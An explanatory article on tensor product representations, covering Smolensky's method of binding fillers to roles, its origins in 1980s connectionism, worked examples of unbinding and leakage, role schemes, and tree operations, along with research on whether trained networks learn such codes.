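# Tensor product representations and their use in explaining neural networks

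## What problem were tensor product representations meant to solve?

A tensor product representation (TPR) is a way of writing a structured object, such as a sentence, a list or a tree, as a single vector (an ordered list of numbers). Each element of the structure (a filler) has a vector, and so does each position or function an element can have (a role). Multiplying a filler's vector with its role's vector binds the two, and adding up the products gives a vector for the whole structure. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed the method in 1987 as a way of designing neural networks that could handle things like language. Researchers have since also used it to explain networks that were not designed this way. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that ordinary trained networks, including large language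 models, learn much the same kind of vector on their own.

### Activation vectors, local and distributed

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. At any moment each unit has an activation, which is a number. A typical unit computes its activation by multiplying the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adding up the results and applying a fixed function to the total. An activation vector lists the activations of a group of units in a fixed order. For example, three units with activations 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 give the vector [0.9, 0.1, 0.4]. The vector at a layer between the input and the output is called a hidden state. Training adjusts the weights without labelling what the hidden states represent, so investigators have to work that out.

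A group of units can represent things in two broad ways. In a local representation each thing has its own unit, while in a distributed representation each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, used a local representation for its input and a distributed one for its output. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, gave it seven letters at a time and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven places had its own group of 29 input units, 26 for the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. Only one unit in each group was on at a time, so 196 of the 203 input units were off. The output had 21 units for features of articulation, such as voicing and vowel height, and five more for stress and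 syllable boundaries. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives the example of the vowel in "we", where the units for "front", "tensed" and "high-frequency" are at 1 and those for "back", "stop" and "nasal" are at 0. Other sounds use the same units in other combinations.

Twenty-six on-off units can represent only 26 things if each thing has its own unit, but a distributed code can use any of their roughly 67 million patterns. The more interesting advantage of distributed codes is that similar things can have similar patterns, so that what a network learns about one spreads to the others. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, imagine a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning this changes the connections that lead out of the units active in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla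 pattern uses many of the same units, so the change also makes the network more likely to represent gorillas as liking onions. If each animal had its own unit, learning about chimpanzees would not change the gorilla's connections.

### The binding problem

A symbolic structure is a group of discrete symbols whose arrangement matters. The expressions 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same symbols but have different values, and "if P, then Q" means something different from "if Q, then P". Linguists usually draw a sentence as a tree with words at the tips of its branches. A conventional computer program can store such a tree directly because every item in its memory has an address, but a vector of activations has no obvious counterpart to the tree's branches.

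Connectionist models, as researchers in the 1980s called their neural networks, commonly represented several things at once by adding their vectors. Suppose that the words of a small language have these vectors:

- cats = [1, 0, 2]
- chase = [0, 3, 1]
- dogs = [2, 1, 0]

The sums for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" are both [3, 4, 3]. Longer vectors or better-chosen numbers would not help, because addition ignores order. Later parts of the network cannot recover the order either, because they receive the same input in both cases and so compute the same output. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe a network that reverses a sequence of numbers, turning 2, 1, 7 into 7, 1, 2. If its hidden state were a plain sum of number vectors, it would give the same answer for 2, 7, 1, and at least one of the two answers would be wrong. Yet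 the small networks that Zhang and McCoy trained to reverse sequences of six numbers reached perfect accuracy, so their hidden states must encode the order somehow.

The binding problem, as cognitive scientists call it, is the question of how a network joins pieces of information that belong together, such as a word and its place in the sentence. They usually mean the brain when they speak of a network, and their literature on the problem goes back at least to the early 1980s.

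One solution is to treat every combination as a separate item, with unrelated vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. The sums for the two sentences then differ. But this requires a very large number of items, which is why McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models work this way. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, showed how quickly the number grows. They considered someone who believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. As a set of such items, the belief is John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient. But the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has the same six items. Distinguishing the two beliefs requires more specific items, such as one for being the agent of a loving of Mary, and soon there are about as many items as sentences.

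Smolensky points out that this problem also affects a code that adds up letters bound to positions. If the pairs "ab" and "cd" are put on the same units, the result is identical to that for "ad" and "cb". Such a code also needs finer roles to keep the pairs apart, but unlike a set of unanalysed, unrelated items, it can build them from vectors it already has.

### Why separate registers were not enough

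The usual remedy in the 1980s was to give each position its own pool of units. With one pool each for subject, verb and object, the two sentences get different vectors:

- "cats chase dogs" = [1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 1, 2, 1, 0]
- "dogs chase cats" = [2, 1, 0, 0, 3, 1, 1, 0, 2]

NETtalk's seven groups of input units worked like this. So did a scheme that Hinton and colleagues sketched for the chimpanzee example, in which one module holds the pattern for the agent (chimpanzees) and another holds the pattern for the thing liked (onions). The code for the animal or the food can be distributed to any degree within its module, but a pattern is marked as the agent only by the module it is in. "What is localized is the role," they wrote. Smolensky compared such pools to registers, the fixed storage slots of a conventional computer.

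Smolensky thought registers were a poor fit for neural networks. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, the 1987 conference paper that introduced tensor product representations, he objected that registers set a rigid limit on length. A network with three pools, one for each word, holds three words perfectly well but has nowhere to put a fourth, whereas connectionist memories normally get worse gradually as they fill up. NETtalk had a similar limit. Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose a window of seven letters partly because they lacked the computing power for larger networks, and they acknowledged that the network therefore missed some information about pronunciation and stress that lay further away.

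Registers also prevent the kind of generalization that made distributed codes attractive. "Cats" in the subject pool and "cats" in the object pool are patterns over different units with different outgoing connections, so the network has to learn the same thing about cats twice, once as subjects and once as objects. Separate pools also can't make one position similar to another, though a designer may have good reason to want the third moment of a sound treated much like the fourth.

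Smolensky proposed making the positions themselves distributed, so that each one is a pattern over a shared set of units. He illustrated this with a speech signal whose energy varies over time. Five units encode the time, and time 4 is a pattern that peaks at the fourth unit. The patterns for nearby times can overlap, which lets a network apply some of what it learns about one moment to the next. The number of positions also needs no fixed maximum. As a structure fills more of them, the overlap makes their patterns harder to tell apart, and the code degrades gradually. How much overlap a code can tolerate can be analyzed mathematically.

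Once positions no longer have separate pools of units, all the words of a sentence share the same units, and there must be another way to record which word goes where. Hinton and colleagues had already outlined an answer, which Hinton first described in 1981. They observed that the representation of a whole cannot just be the sum of the representations of its parts. The network should first combine the identity of each part with its role into a new pattern, and then add up those patterns. Smolensky supplied a general operation for the combining step, the tensor product, and an account of when the parts can be recovered. He also showed that most earlier schemes were special cases. For example, the tensor product produces NETtalk's input when every letter and every position is represented by a vector with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else.

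### From the connectionist revival to the 1990 article

Little work was done on neural networks in the 1970s. Research revived in the 1980s, and the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), which included the chapter by Hinton and colleagues, became the central text of connectionism. Many connectionists hoped to explain thinking as the spread of activation through a network, with little or no need for symbols and rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They took this to show that mental representations have parts that can be rearranged. In their view, connectionist networks either lacked such parts or merely implemented a symbol system on different hardware.

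Smolensky wrote in 1990 that the work on tensor products began as a response to this attack. The conference paper dates from 1987 and the attack appeared in print in 1988, so he presumably knew the argument from an earlier version. His long 1990 article in *Artificial Intelligence* gave the definitions and proofs that the conference paper had only surveyed. In it, he took a position between the two camps. He thought that a network that merely implemented a symbolic program might be faster and survive damage better, but would be just as brittle as the program. He also thought that a connectionism that ignored symbols would discard most of what researchers in linguistics and artificial intelligence had learned about the problems to be solved. He wanted vectors that could be usefully described in terms of symbols, and processes that worked on those vectors in the ordinary connectionist way,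 with many units acting in parallel.

Some connectionists thought theorists did not need to design representations of sentences. They reasoned that children learn to represent sentences without being told how, so a network with the right learning rule would too. Smolensky gave five reasons to design them anyway. He judged the learning methods of the day too weak for the job, and he wanted ready-made codes for sentences so that experiments on more complex skills could start without waiting for better methods. Those two reasons now have mainly historical interest, because today's language models learn from text without such codes. He also wanted to link connectionist work to existing theories of language, and he noted that the traditional theory of computation is built on formal languages.

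The remaining answer matters most for the later research. Smolensky argued that even if a network did learn to represent language, someone would still have to explain how, and watching it work would not be enough. Observation alone had failed to explain the computations of real nervous systems, and even those of artificial networks that organized themselves to do far simpler things than understand language. He was right that an explanation would still be needed, because language models have learned the task and McCoy and colleagues still describe the mechanisms behind neural networks' behavior as poorly understood.

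### Recurrent networks and transformers

Researchers now try to explain mostly two kinds of network in these terms. One is the recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. Jeffrey Elman described an influential version in 1990. At each step t, the network uses the same weights to compute a new hidden state h<sub>t</sub> from the previous hidden state and the current item x<sub>t</sub>: h<sub>t</sub> = f(h<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>). The hidden state stays the same size however long the sequence gets.

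Two recurrent networks can work as a pair, with an encoder that turns the input into a single vector and a decoder that produces the output from that vector. McCoy and colleagues trained ten such pairs to reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q, and none of them made mistakes on lists that were not in the training data. This setup is convenient for studying binding because the vector has to contain all the information the decoder needs about which letter was in which position.

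Large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. It has one vector, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer, so a ten-token sentence in a model with 40 layers produces 400 hidden states. Each layer updates a token's vector by combining it with information from other tokens' vectors, through an operation called attention. No single vector has to hold the whole sentence, so anyone looking for a sentence's structure must first choose which vectors to examine. For language models, Zhang and McCoy use the vector at the final period, which can draw on every word before it.

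## How does a tensor product representation store and recover a structure?

To build the vector for a structure, Smolensky (1990) first chooses a role scheme, which describes the structure as a set of filler-role pairs. He then binds each filler to its role by taking the tensor product of their vectors, and adds up the products.

A role scheme consists of a set of possible fillers, a set of possible roles and a rule that assigns fillers to roles in any given structure. For strings, the obvious scheme numbers the positions from the left, so "aba" becomes the pairs a-in-position-1, b-in-position-2 and a-in-position-3. The pairs can be listed in any order because each one includes its position. A TPR can therefore rely on addition, which ignores order, and still give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" different vectors.

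The tensor product of two vectors, written f ⊗ r, contains every product of a number from f and a number from r. If f has n numbers and r has m, the result has nm. It is easiest to read as a matrix with a row for each number in f and a column for each number in r, though a network can hold the same numbers as one long activation vector. If the fillers f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub>, … occupy the roles r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>, …, the TPR of the structure is

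s = f<sub>1</sub> ⊗ r<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> ⊗ r<sub>2</sub> + … = Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> ⊗ r<sub>i</sub>

### A two-letter example

Take an alphabet of two letters, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and strings of length two. Let the first position have the role vector r<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0) and the second r<sub>2</sub> = (0.6, 0.8). Both role vectors have length 1, and they overlap on purpose, like the patterns for neighbouring moments in Smolensky's speech example. The two strings AB and BA then have these matrices:

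```
AB  =  A ⊗ r1  +  B ⊗ r2  =  [ 1  0 ]  +  [ 0    0   ]  =  [ 1    0   ]
                             [ 0  0 ]     [ 0.6  0.8 ]     [ 0.6  0.8 ]

BA  =  B ⊗ r1  +  A ⊗ r2  =  [ 0  0 ]  +  [ 0.6  0.8 ]  =  [ 0.6  0.8 ]
                             [ 1  0 ]     [ 0    0   ]     [ 1    0   ]
```

Written as vectors, the strings are (1, 0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8, 1, 0). Each letter's vector here has a single 1 and is 0 elsewhere, so the top row of each matrix is the vector of A's role and the bottom row is the vector of B's role. With distributed letter vectors, every row would mix contributions from both letters and the roles would be hard to see in the numbers, but the same method would recover the letters just as well.

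### Exact unbinding

Multiplying the matrix by a suitable vector recovers the letter in a given position. The vector for the first position is u<sub>1</sub> = (1, −0.75). With the matrix for AB, the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × (−0.75) = 1 and the bottom row gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0. The result is (1, 0), which is A. The same vector applied to the matrix for BA gives (0, 1), which is B. The vector for the second position is u<sub>2</sub> = (0, 1.25), which gives B from AB and A from BA.

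Smolensky calls these unbinding vectors. They work because of their inner products with the role vectors (the inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers). The inner product of u<sub>1</sub> with r<sub>1</sub> is 1, and with r<sub>2</sub> it is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. For u<sub>2</sub> it is the other way round. Now suppose that every role in a structure has such a vector, so that u<sub>i</sub> · r<sub>j</sub> is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the whole structure by u<sub>i</sub> turns each product f<sub>j</sub> ⊗ r<sub>j</sub> into the filler f<sub>j</sub> times the number r<sub>j</sub> · u<sub>i</sub>, so only one filler survives:

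s u<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> f<sub>j</sub> (r<sub>j</sub> · u<sub>i</sub>) = f<sub>i</sub>

Unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Each role vector then has a part at right angles to all the others, and rescaling that part gives the unbinding vector. In the example, the part of r<sub>1</sub> at right angles to r<sub>2</sub> is r<sub>1</sub> − 0.6 r<sub>2</sub> = (0.64, −0.48). Its inner product with r<sub>1</sub> is 0.64, so dividing it by 0.64 gives the unbinding vector (1, −0.75). Mathematicians call the set of unbinding vectors the dual basis. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024), a paper on representing images, gives a compact proof that they exist. If the role vectors are the columns of a matrix, linear independence guarantees that the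 matrix has a left inverse, and the rows of that inverse are the unbinding vectors.

The condition fails if we add a third position with role vector r<sub>3</sub> = (0.6, −0.8), because r<sub>2</sub> + r<sub>3</sub> = (1.2, 0) = 1.2 r<sub>1</sub>. Any vector at right angles to both r<sub>2</sub> and r<sub>3</sub> is then also at right angles to r<sub>1</sub>, so the first position has no unbinding vector. Exact unbinding requires each role vector to have at least as many numbers as there are roles, which is one reason why large structures take many numbers to represent.

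The theorem also requires that no role has more than one filler. If two letters share a role, unbinding it returns the sum of their vectors. The filler vectors don't have to be linearly independent; they only have to differ, so that one can tell which filler unbinding has returned.

Because the tensor product treats its two factors alike, the same procedure can also recover a role from its filler. Multiplying the matrix for AB by A from the left gives the top row, (1, 0), which is r<sub>1</sub>. For the string AA, the result is (1.6, 0.8), the sum of r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>, because A fills both roles.

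Recovery is exact only if the stored numbers are exact. The unbinding vectors in the example have length 1.25, so unbinding can make an error in the matrix up to 1.25 times as large. If the two roles were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.99 between them, the unbinding vectors would have a length of about 7. The theorem would still apply, but an error could become about 7 times as large.

### Leakage between roles

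Computing each unbinding vector requires knowing all the roles in use. Smolensky also describes self-addressing unbinding, which takes less computation because it multiplies by the role vector itself. For the first letter of AB, this means multiplying the matrix by (1, 0) instead of (1, −0.75). The result is (1, 0.6), or A + 0.6 B, which is the correct letter at full strength plus some of the letter from the second position.

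The 0.6 is the inner product of the two role vectors. Because both have length 1, it is also the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 53 degrees. For role vectors of any length, filler f<sub>j</sub> leaks into the answer for role i with a strength, relative to the correct filler, of

cos θ<sub>ij</sub> × (length of r<sub>j</sub>) / (length of r<sub>i</sub>)

where θ<sub>ij</sub> is the angle between the two role vectors. The leakage disappears when all the roles are orthogonal, that is, at right angles to one another. This explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (2023) concludes that errorless unbinding requires orthogonal vectors, while Smolensky's theorem asks only for linear independence. The stricter condition applies to unbinding with the stored vectors themselves, and the weaker one to unbinding with specially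 computed vectors.

A little leakage often does no harm. If the only possible answers are A and B, then (1, 0.6) is closer to A. But leaks from several roles can add up. In the string ABB, with the third position from above, both Bs are in positions whose role vectors have a cosine of 0.6 with the first. Multiplying by r<sub>1</sub> then gives A + 1.2 B, which is closer to B than to the correct answer, A. How well approximate unbinding works thus depends on how many roles overlap and whether their leaks reinforce or cancel. *Invertible Tree Embeddings using a Cryptographic Role Embedding Scheme* (Haley and Smolensky, 2020) found that a non-exact method worked well for recovering trees and avoided vectors of an intractable size.

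The overlap between roles that causes leakage also produces the generalization that registers lack. Suppose a unit learns to respond to A in the first position, and its incoming weights are A ⊗ r<sub>1</sub>. The inner product of two bindings is the inner product of their fillers times that of their roles, so this unit receives an input of 1 from A in the first position and 0.6 from A in the second. What the network has learned about A in the first position therefore carries over to the second at 60% strength. Orthogonal roles would remove both the leakage and the generalization. If the roles are linearly independent, the network can still tell the positions apart, because a unit with weights A ⊗ u<sub>1</sub> receives no input from A in the second position.

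### Binding as Hebbian learning

A typical unit only adds up weighted inputs and doesn't multiply two activations, so Smolensky described networks with special connections that do. One group of units holds the filler's vector, another holds the role's, and each pair of a filler unit and a role unit has its own binding unit. A junction multiplies the pair's two activations and sends the product to the binding unit. To bind a second filler and role, the network puts their patterns on the filler and role units, and the binding units add the new products to what they already hold.

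If the junctions work in every direction, the same network can unbind. The unbinding vector is placed on the role units, each junction multiplies its role unit's activation by its binding unit's activation, and the filler units add up the resulting products. A network that recovers the filler of only one role doesn't need the junctions, because the unbinding vector can serve as a set of fixed weights, so ordinary units can read a TPR even though they can't build one as simply.

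A network of this kind with one set of filler and role units makes its bindings one at a time but holds them all at once. With extra sets, it could make several in parallel. Smolensky thought it natural for the number of bindings a network can make at once to differ from the number it can hold, and gave human vision as an example. People perceive a scene with a great many features bound to locations, but in any period of about 50 milliseconds the visual system can establish the bindings for only a small region.

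Adding up products on the binding units is formally the same as Hebbian learning, a much older idea about memory named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection in proportion to the product of the activations at its two ends. For example, two role units might be connected to two filler units by four connections, all with weight 0. If r<sub>1</sub> is presented with A, then r<sub>2</sub> with B, and each weight grows by the product of the activations, the four weights become 1, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, which is the matrix for AB. Putting r<sub>1</sub> on the role units and letting activation flow through the connections then produces (1, 0.6) on the filler units. Self-addressing unbinding is therefore recall from a Hebbian memory, and a TPR is what such a memory contains after it has associated each role with its filler.

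Leakage is therefore a familiar problem, because Hebbian learning recalls associations correctly only if the input patterns are orthogonal. The delta rule, introduced by Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, requires only that the patterns be linearly independent. Over many presentations, it compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For the pairs in AB, it would settle on a matrix with the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), which turns r<sub>1</sub> into exactly A and r<sub>2</sub> into exactly B. Smolensky suggested that such matrices could replace the Hebbian ones. But they are harder to write down and analyze, and a network would need repeated exposure to all the pairs to construct one, whereas it can extend a TPR by adding a single product.

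A network can learn the unbinding vectors by the same rule. It learns a set of connections that turn each role vector into a pattern with a single active unit, a different unit for each role. Sending that pattern backwards through the same connections produces the role's unbinding vector. In the example, r<sub>2</sub> activates the second unit, and sending that pattern back produces (0, 1.25), the unbinding vector for the second position.

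TPRs and associative memories are formally equivalent but differ in practice. The numbers in an associative memory are connection weights, which change slowly and are used to look things up, whereas the numbers in a TPR are activations, which give later parts of the network a whole structure to work on at once. The distinction is less sharp in systems that set their connection weights as they process an input, as some forms of attention in transformers do.

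### Choosing the roles

None of the mathematics says which roles a structure has. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), an early study of trained networks, compared six role schemes for sequences of digits. For the sequence 3, 1, 1, 6 they assign these roles:

| Digit | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Tree position | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
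| 3 | 1st | 4th | (0, 3) | #_1 | L | r |
| 1 | 2nd | 3rd | (1, 2) | 3_1 | RLL | r |
| 1 | 3rd | 2nd | (2, 1) | 1_6 | RLR | r |
| 6 | 4th | 1st | (3, 0) | 1_# | RR | r |

Bidirectional roles count the digits on either side. In the neighbour scheme, a role consists of the digit before and the digit after, with # for the edge of the sequence. Tree positions give the left and right turns from the top of a tree to the digit. In a bag of words, all the digits share one role, r, so the TPR is (f<sub>3</sub> + f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>6</sub>) ⊗ r. This amounts to the plain sum of the fillers, so the order is lost. Roles can also form a continuum, such as the moments of a speech signal, and then an integral replaces the sum.

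Smolensky calls a role scheme faithful if no two structures have the same set of filler-role pairs. Left-to-right positions are faithful for strings, but neighbour roles are not, because "aaa" and "aaaa" both consist of an a at the left edge, an a between two others and an a at the right edge. The longer string has two a's between others, but a set lists the pair only once. A neighbour role can also have several fillers. In "pitpat", both i and a stand between p and t, so unbinding that role gives the sum of the two vowels' vectors. Widening the context to k neighbours on each side makes the scheme faithful for all strings of up to 2k + 1 letters.

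Positional roles work less well than roles based on neighbouring letters when a network has to hold several structures at the same time. Positional roles give the same sum for "ab" and "cd" as for "ad" and "cb", namely (a + c) ⊗ r<sub>1</sub> + (b + d) ⊗ r<sub>2</sub>. If the role of the first letter in "ab" is instead "has b as its right neighbour", and the vector of b is used for that role, each pair of letters becomes a single binding. The sum for "ab" and "cd" is a ⊗ b + c ⊗ d, and the sum for "ad" and "cb" is a ⊗ d + c ⊗ b. These sums differ by (a − c) ⊗ (b − d), which is zero only if a and c, or b and d, have the same vector.

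The best scheme also depends on the task. The last sound of a regular English verb determines its past-tense ending: "weed" adds a syllable, "buzz" adds a d sound and "bus" adds a t sound. A network that encodes sounds by their neighbours has direct access to the sound just before the end of the word, while one that counts positions from the left would have to learn the rule separately for each verb length.

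### What shared bindings prevent a memory from learning

An associative memory links one vector to another, for instance the vector of a string to the vector of its meaning. Suppose the strings are ax, bx, ay and by, with left-to-right roles. Exchanging a for b in the first position changes the vector by the same amount whatever the second letter is, so

(vector of ax) − (vector of bx) = (vector of ay) − (vector of by)

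Any one of the four is therefore a weighted sum of the other three, so they are linearly dependent. Longer or better-chosen vectors for the letters and positions would not change this, and neither would a different binding operation, because the equation depends only on the four strings sharing their bindings and the code adding those bindings up.

If a memory's output is a weighted sum of its input, its outputs satisfy the same equation, so the outputs it learns for ax, bx and ay determine its output for by. Adding a threshold doesn't allow a unit to be on for ax and by but off for bx and ay. The inputs that the unit receives from ax and by have the same total as those from bx and ay, so the first two can't both be above the threshold while the other two are below it. Smolensky proved that with linearly independent filler and role vectors, the delta rule can store arbitrary associations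 to a set of strings, such as ax, bx and ay, as long as no equation of this kind holds among them.

Even when the vectors for letters and positions are all orthogonal and have length 1, the simpler Hebbian memory can return a mixture of items. Given a two-letter string, it returns the correct item plus half of the item for each other stored string that has one of the same letters in the same position.

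How serious the limitation is depends on what the memory has to learn. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Learning the Past Tense*, trained a small network with eight input units and eight output units. Each input pattern had one active unit from units 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and one from 7 and 8, which makes 18 patterns. At most eight patterns over eight units can be linearly independent, but the network learned all 18 associations when the rule was to keep the first two active units and swap 7 with 8. Each part of the output depended on one part of the input, so the shared bindings helped. The network also learned one exception, in which 1, 4, 7 stayed unchanged. After 40 rounds of training on the full set, it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, but after 500 rounds it was nearly always right. It could learn the exception because a threshold unit is correct whenever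 its input falls on the right side of the threshold. Thresholds would not have let the network learn the on-off pattern for ax, bx, ay and by.

One way round the obstacle is to add hidden units that respond to combinations of bindings, which Smolensky expected would often be necessary. The other is to change the roles. With right-neighbour roles, the four strings become a ⊗ x, b ⊗ x, a ⊗ y and b ⊗ y, which are linearly independent if a and b are linearly independent and x and y are too. However, the strings then no longer share any bindings, so the memory has less to generalize from.

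The regularity that restricts a TPR as a memory also gives researchers a pattern to look for. McCoy and colleagues note that in any TPR with left-to-right roles, the vector for Q M Z minus that for Q S plus that for V S must equal the vector for V M Z. An arbitrary encoding of strings would satisfy such equations only by coincidence.

### Registers and the past-tense model as special cases

Earlier networks differed in whether their fillers and roles were local or distributed. If the role vectors in the two-letter example were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first column of the matrix would hold only the first letter's vector and the second column only the second letter's, so the columns would be registers. Likewise, the nine numbers that represented "cats chase dogs" in three separate pools are the columns, in order, of the TPR with the role vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

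Smolensky calls this arrangement semi-local when the fillers are distributed patterns, and purely local when each filler also has its own unit. McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of how people recognize four-letter words contains both. At its lowest level, each of the four positions has a pool of units for line segments, and a letter is a pattern over that pool. At the next level, each position has one unit for every letter of the alphabet.

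If every unit's activation is a weighted sum, a network with distributed roles can behave exactly like one with registers, apart from limits on the number of items, because a fixed matrix converts one code into the other. Even then, damage to a few units affects the two networks differently, and they differ in what they learn easily. The equivalence does not hold for networks with nonlinear units.

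The past-tense model of Rumelhart and McClelland is the most elaborate of the fully distributed cases. The network received the sounds of a verb's base form, such as "come", and had to produce those of its past tense, "came". Rumelhart and McClelland started from a proposal by the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren to describe a word as a set of triples, each containing a sound and the ones before and after it. "Came" then consists of #-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-#. They called these triples Wickelphones. With 35 different sounds there are 42,875 of them, not counting those at the edges of words, and connecting every input triple to every output triple would have taken about two billion connections. The triples also left out similarities between sounds, although the rules of the past tense apply to kinds of sounds.

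They therefore described each sound by four features, such as whether it is a vowel and whether it is made at the front or the back of the mouth. Ten units are enough for the values of these features, and an eleventh marks the edge of a word. Three such groups of units, one for each sound, could represent a triple with 33 units. But if a second triple is also present, the 33 units don't indicate which features belong together. This is the binding problem within a single word, and they solved it with units that each stand for a combination of three features, one from each sound in a triple. For example, one of these units is active for any vowel between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air, as in k-ay-m.

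In TPR terms, the filler is the middle sound and the role is its pair of neighbours. The role is itself a small structure with its own filler and role, so the code for the vowel in "weed" is a product of three vectors, w ⊗ i ⊗ d. Repeating this step lets a TPR represent trees.

The model fits the formula closely but not exactly. Three features can be combined in 11 × 10 × 11 = 1,210 ways, but Rumelhart and McClelland kept only 460 of these combinations because they considered the rest largely redundant. A triple activates 16 of these units, whereas the full product would activate 64. The model also turns on additional units for similar contexts, to encourage generalization. It does not add a word's triples together, so a unit activated by two triples has the same value, 1, as a unit activated by one. Smolensky acknowledged that models like this need a version of TPRs that uses logical "or"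 instead of addition, and that version has different mathematical properties from the one his theorems describe.

In *On Language and Connectionism*, the linguists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince (1988) criticized the encoding for turning a word such as "strip" into an unordered collection of triples, and for giving the model no separate access to the middle sound of a triple. No single unit stands for the middle sound or for one of its features, but a later unit can respond to such a feature if it has equal weights from all the combinations that contain it. Each feature of each sound still appears in four of the combinations that a triple activates. The loss of order is more serious in principle, because neighbour roles are not faithful, but none of the 506 verbs in the simulations was confused with another.

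## How are nested structures represented, and what does that cost?

Phrases can contain other phrases, but a numbered list of positions does not record which words form a phrase. Smolensky's 1990 article therefore extends TPRs to binary trees, in which every branching point has two branches and the symbols are at the tips. Binary trees can represent many kinds of structure, and the programming language Lisp builds its data from pairs in the same way. Trees with more branches at each point need only more roles.

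### One role for every path

A tip's position in a tree is the path that leads to it from the top. Smolensky writes a path as a string of digits, with 0 for a left branch and 1 for a right branch, and gives every path its own role. The digits run from right to left, so r<sub>01</sub> is the role of the tip that one reaches by going right and then left. In the tree (a (b c)), the symbol a is the left branch and the pair (b c) is the right branch. The TPR of the tree is

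s = a ⊗ r<sub>0</sub> + b ⊗ r<sub>01</sub> + c ⊗ r<sub>11</sub>

A tree consisting of the single symbol a has an empty path, and its TPR is a ⊗ r<sub>ε</sub>, where ε is the empty string.

Symbols appear only at the tips of a tree, so a tree with a symbol at r<sub>0</sub> must leave r<sub>00</sub> and r<sub>10</sub> empty. Adding two trees' vectors can break this rule. If one tree has the symbol *a* at r<sub>0</sub> and another has *b* at r<sub>00</sub>, their sum has *b* below *a*. A network that works on such vectors can therefore easily produce one that does not correspond to any tree.

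### Tree operations as matrices

Three operations are enough to take apart and build any binary tree: taking the left subtree, taking the right subtree and joining two trees. They are called car, cdr and cons in Lisp. Smolensky proved that each corresponds to a linear map on the vectors that represent the trees, so a layer of ordinary units with fixed weights can carry it out in one step.

Taking the right subtree only requires changing the roles. Every path into the right subtree starts with a right branch, so its string ends in 1. The map removes that 1, and it turns every binding whose role does not end in 1 into zero. For (a (b c)) this gives:

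- a ⊗ r<sub>0</sub> becomes 0
- b ⊗ r<sub>01</sub> becomes b ⊗ r<sub>0</sub>
- c ⊗ r<sub>11</sub> becomes c ⊗ r<sub>1</sub>

The sum of the results is b ⊗ r<sub>0</sub> + c ⊗ r<sub>1</sub>, the TPR of (b c). Taking the left subtree of (b c) removes the final 0 from the role of b and turns the binding of c into zero, which leaves b ⊗ r<sub>ε</sub>, the symbol b on its own.

Joining reverses this by adding a 0 to the end of every role string in the first tree and a 1 to the end of every role string in the second, then summing the two vectors. Joining b and c gives b ⊗ r<sub>0</sub> + c ⊗ r<sub>1</sub>, and joining a with that pair gives the TPR of (a (b c)) again.

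These maps change only the roles, not the fillers, so they work equally well for a symbol that the network has never seen in a tree. The role vectors must be linearly independent, because if one were a weighted sum of others, the map's effect on the others would determine its effect on that one, and the result would usually be wrong.

Two linear maps applied in sequence can be combined into a single matrix, so a network can take the right subtree and then its left subtree in one step, while a Lisp program needs two. In the example, this operation finds b. In *Distributed Recursive Structure Processing*, Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky combined longer chains of these operations into a single matrix that turns the tree of a passive sentence into a tree for its meaning. If the filler vectors are linearly independent, a network can also find a symbol anywhere in the tree in one step, by unbinding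 its filler to recover its role.

A list can be represented as a tree whose left branch holds the first item and whose right branch holds the rest. Taking the right subtree then removes the first item and moves the others up one place.

### Roles built from other roles

The maps work with any linearly independent role vectors, so a designer could choose a separate vector for every path. Legendre and colleagues instead built all of them from two vectors, r<sub>0</sub> for left and r<sub>1</sub> for right, by making r<sub>01</sub> the tensor product r<sub>0</sub> ⊗ r<sub>1</sub> and so on. The formula for the example tree then factors:

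s = a ⊗ r<sub>0</sub> + b ⊗ r<sub>0</sub> ⊗ r<sub>1</sub> + c ⊗ r<sub>1</sub> ⊗ r<sub>1</sub> = a ⊗ r<sub>0</sub> + (b ⊗ r<sub>0</sub> + c ⊗ r<sub>1</sub>) ⊗ r<sub>1</sub>

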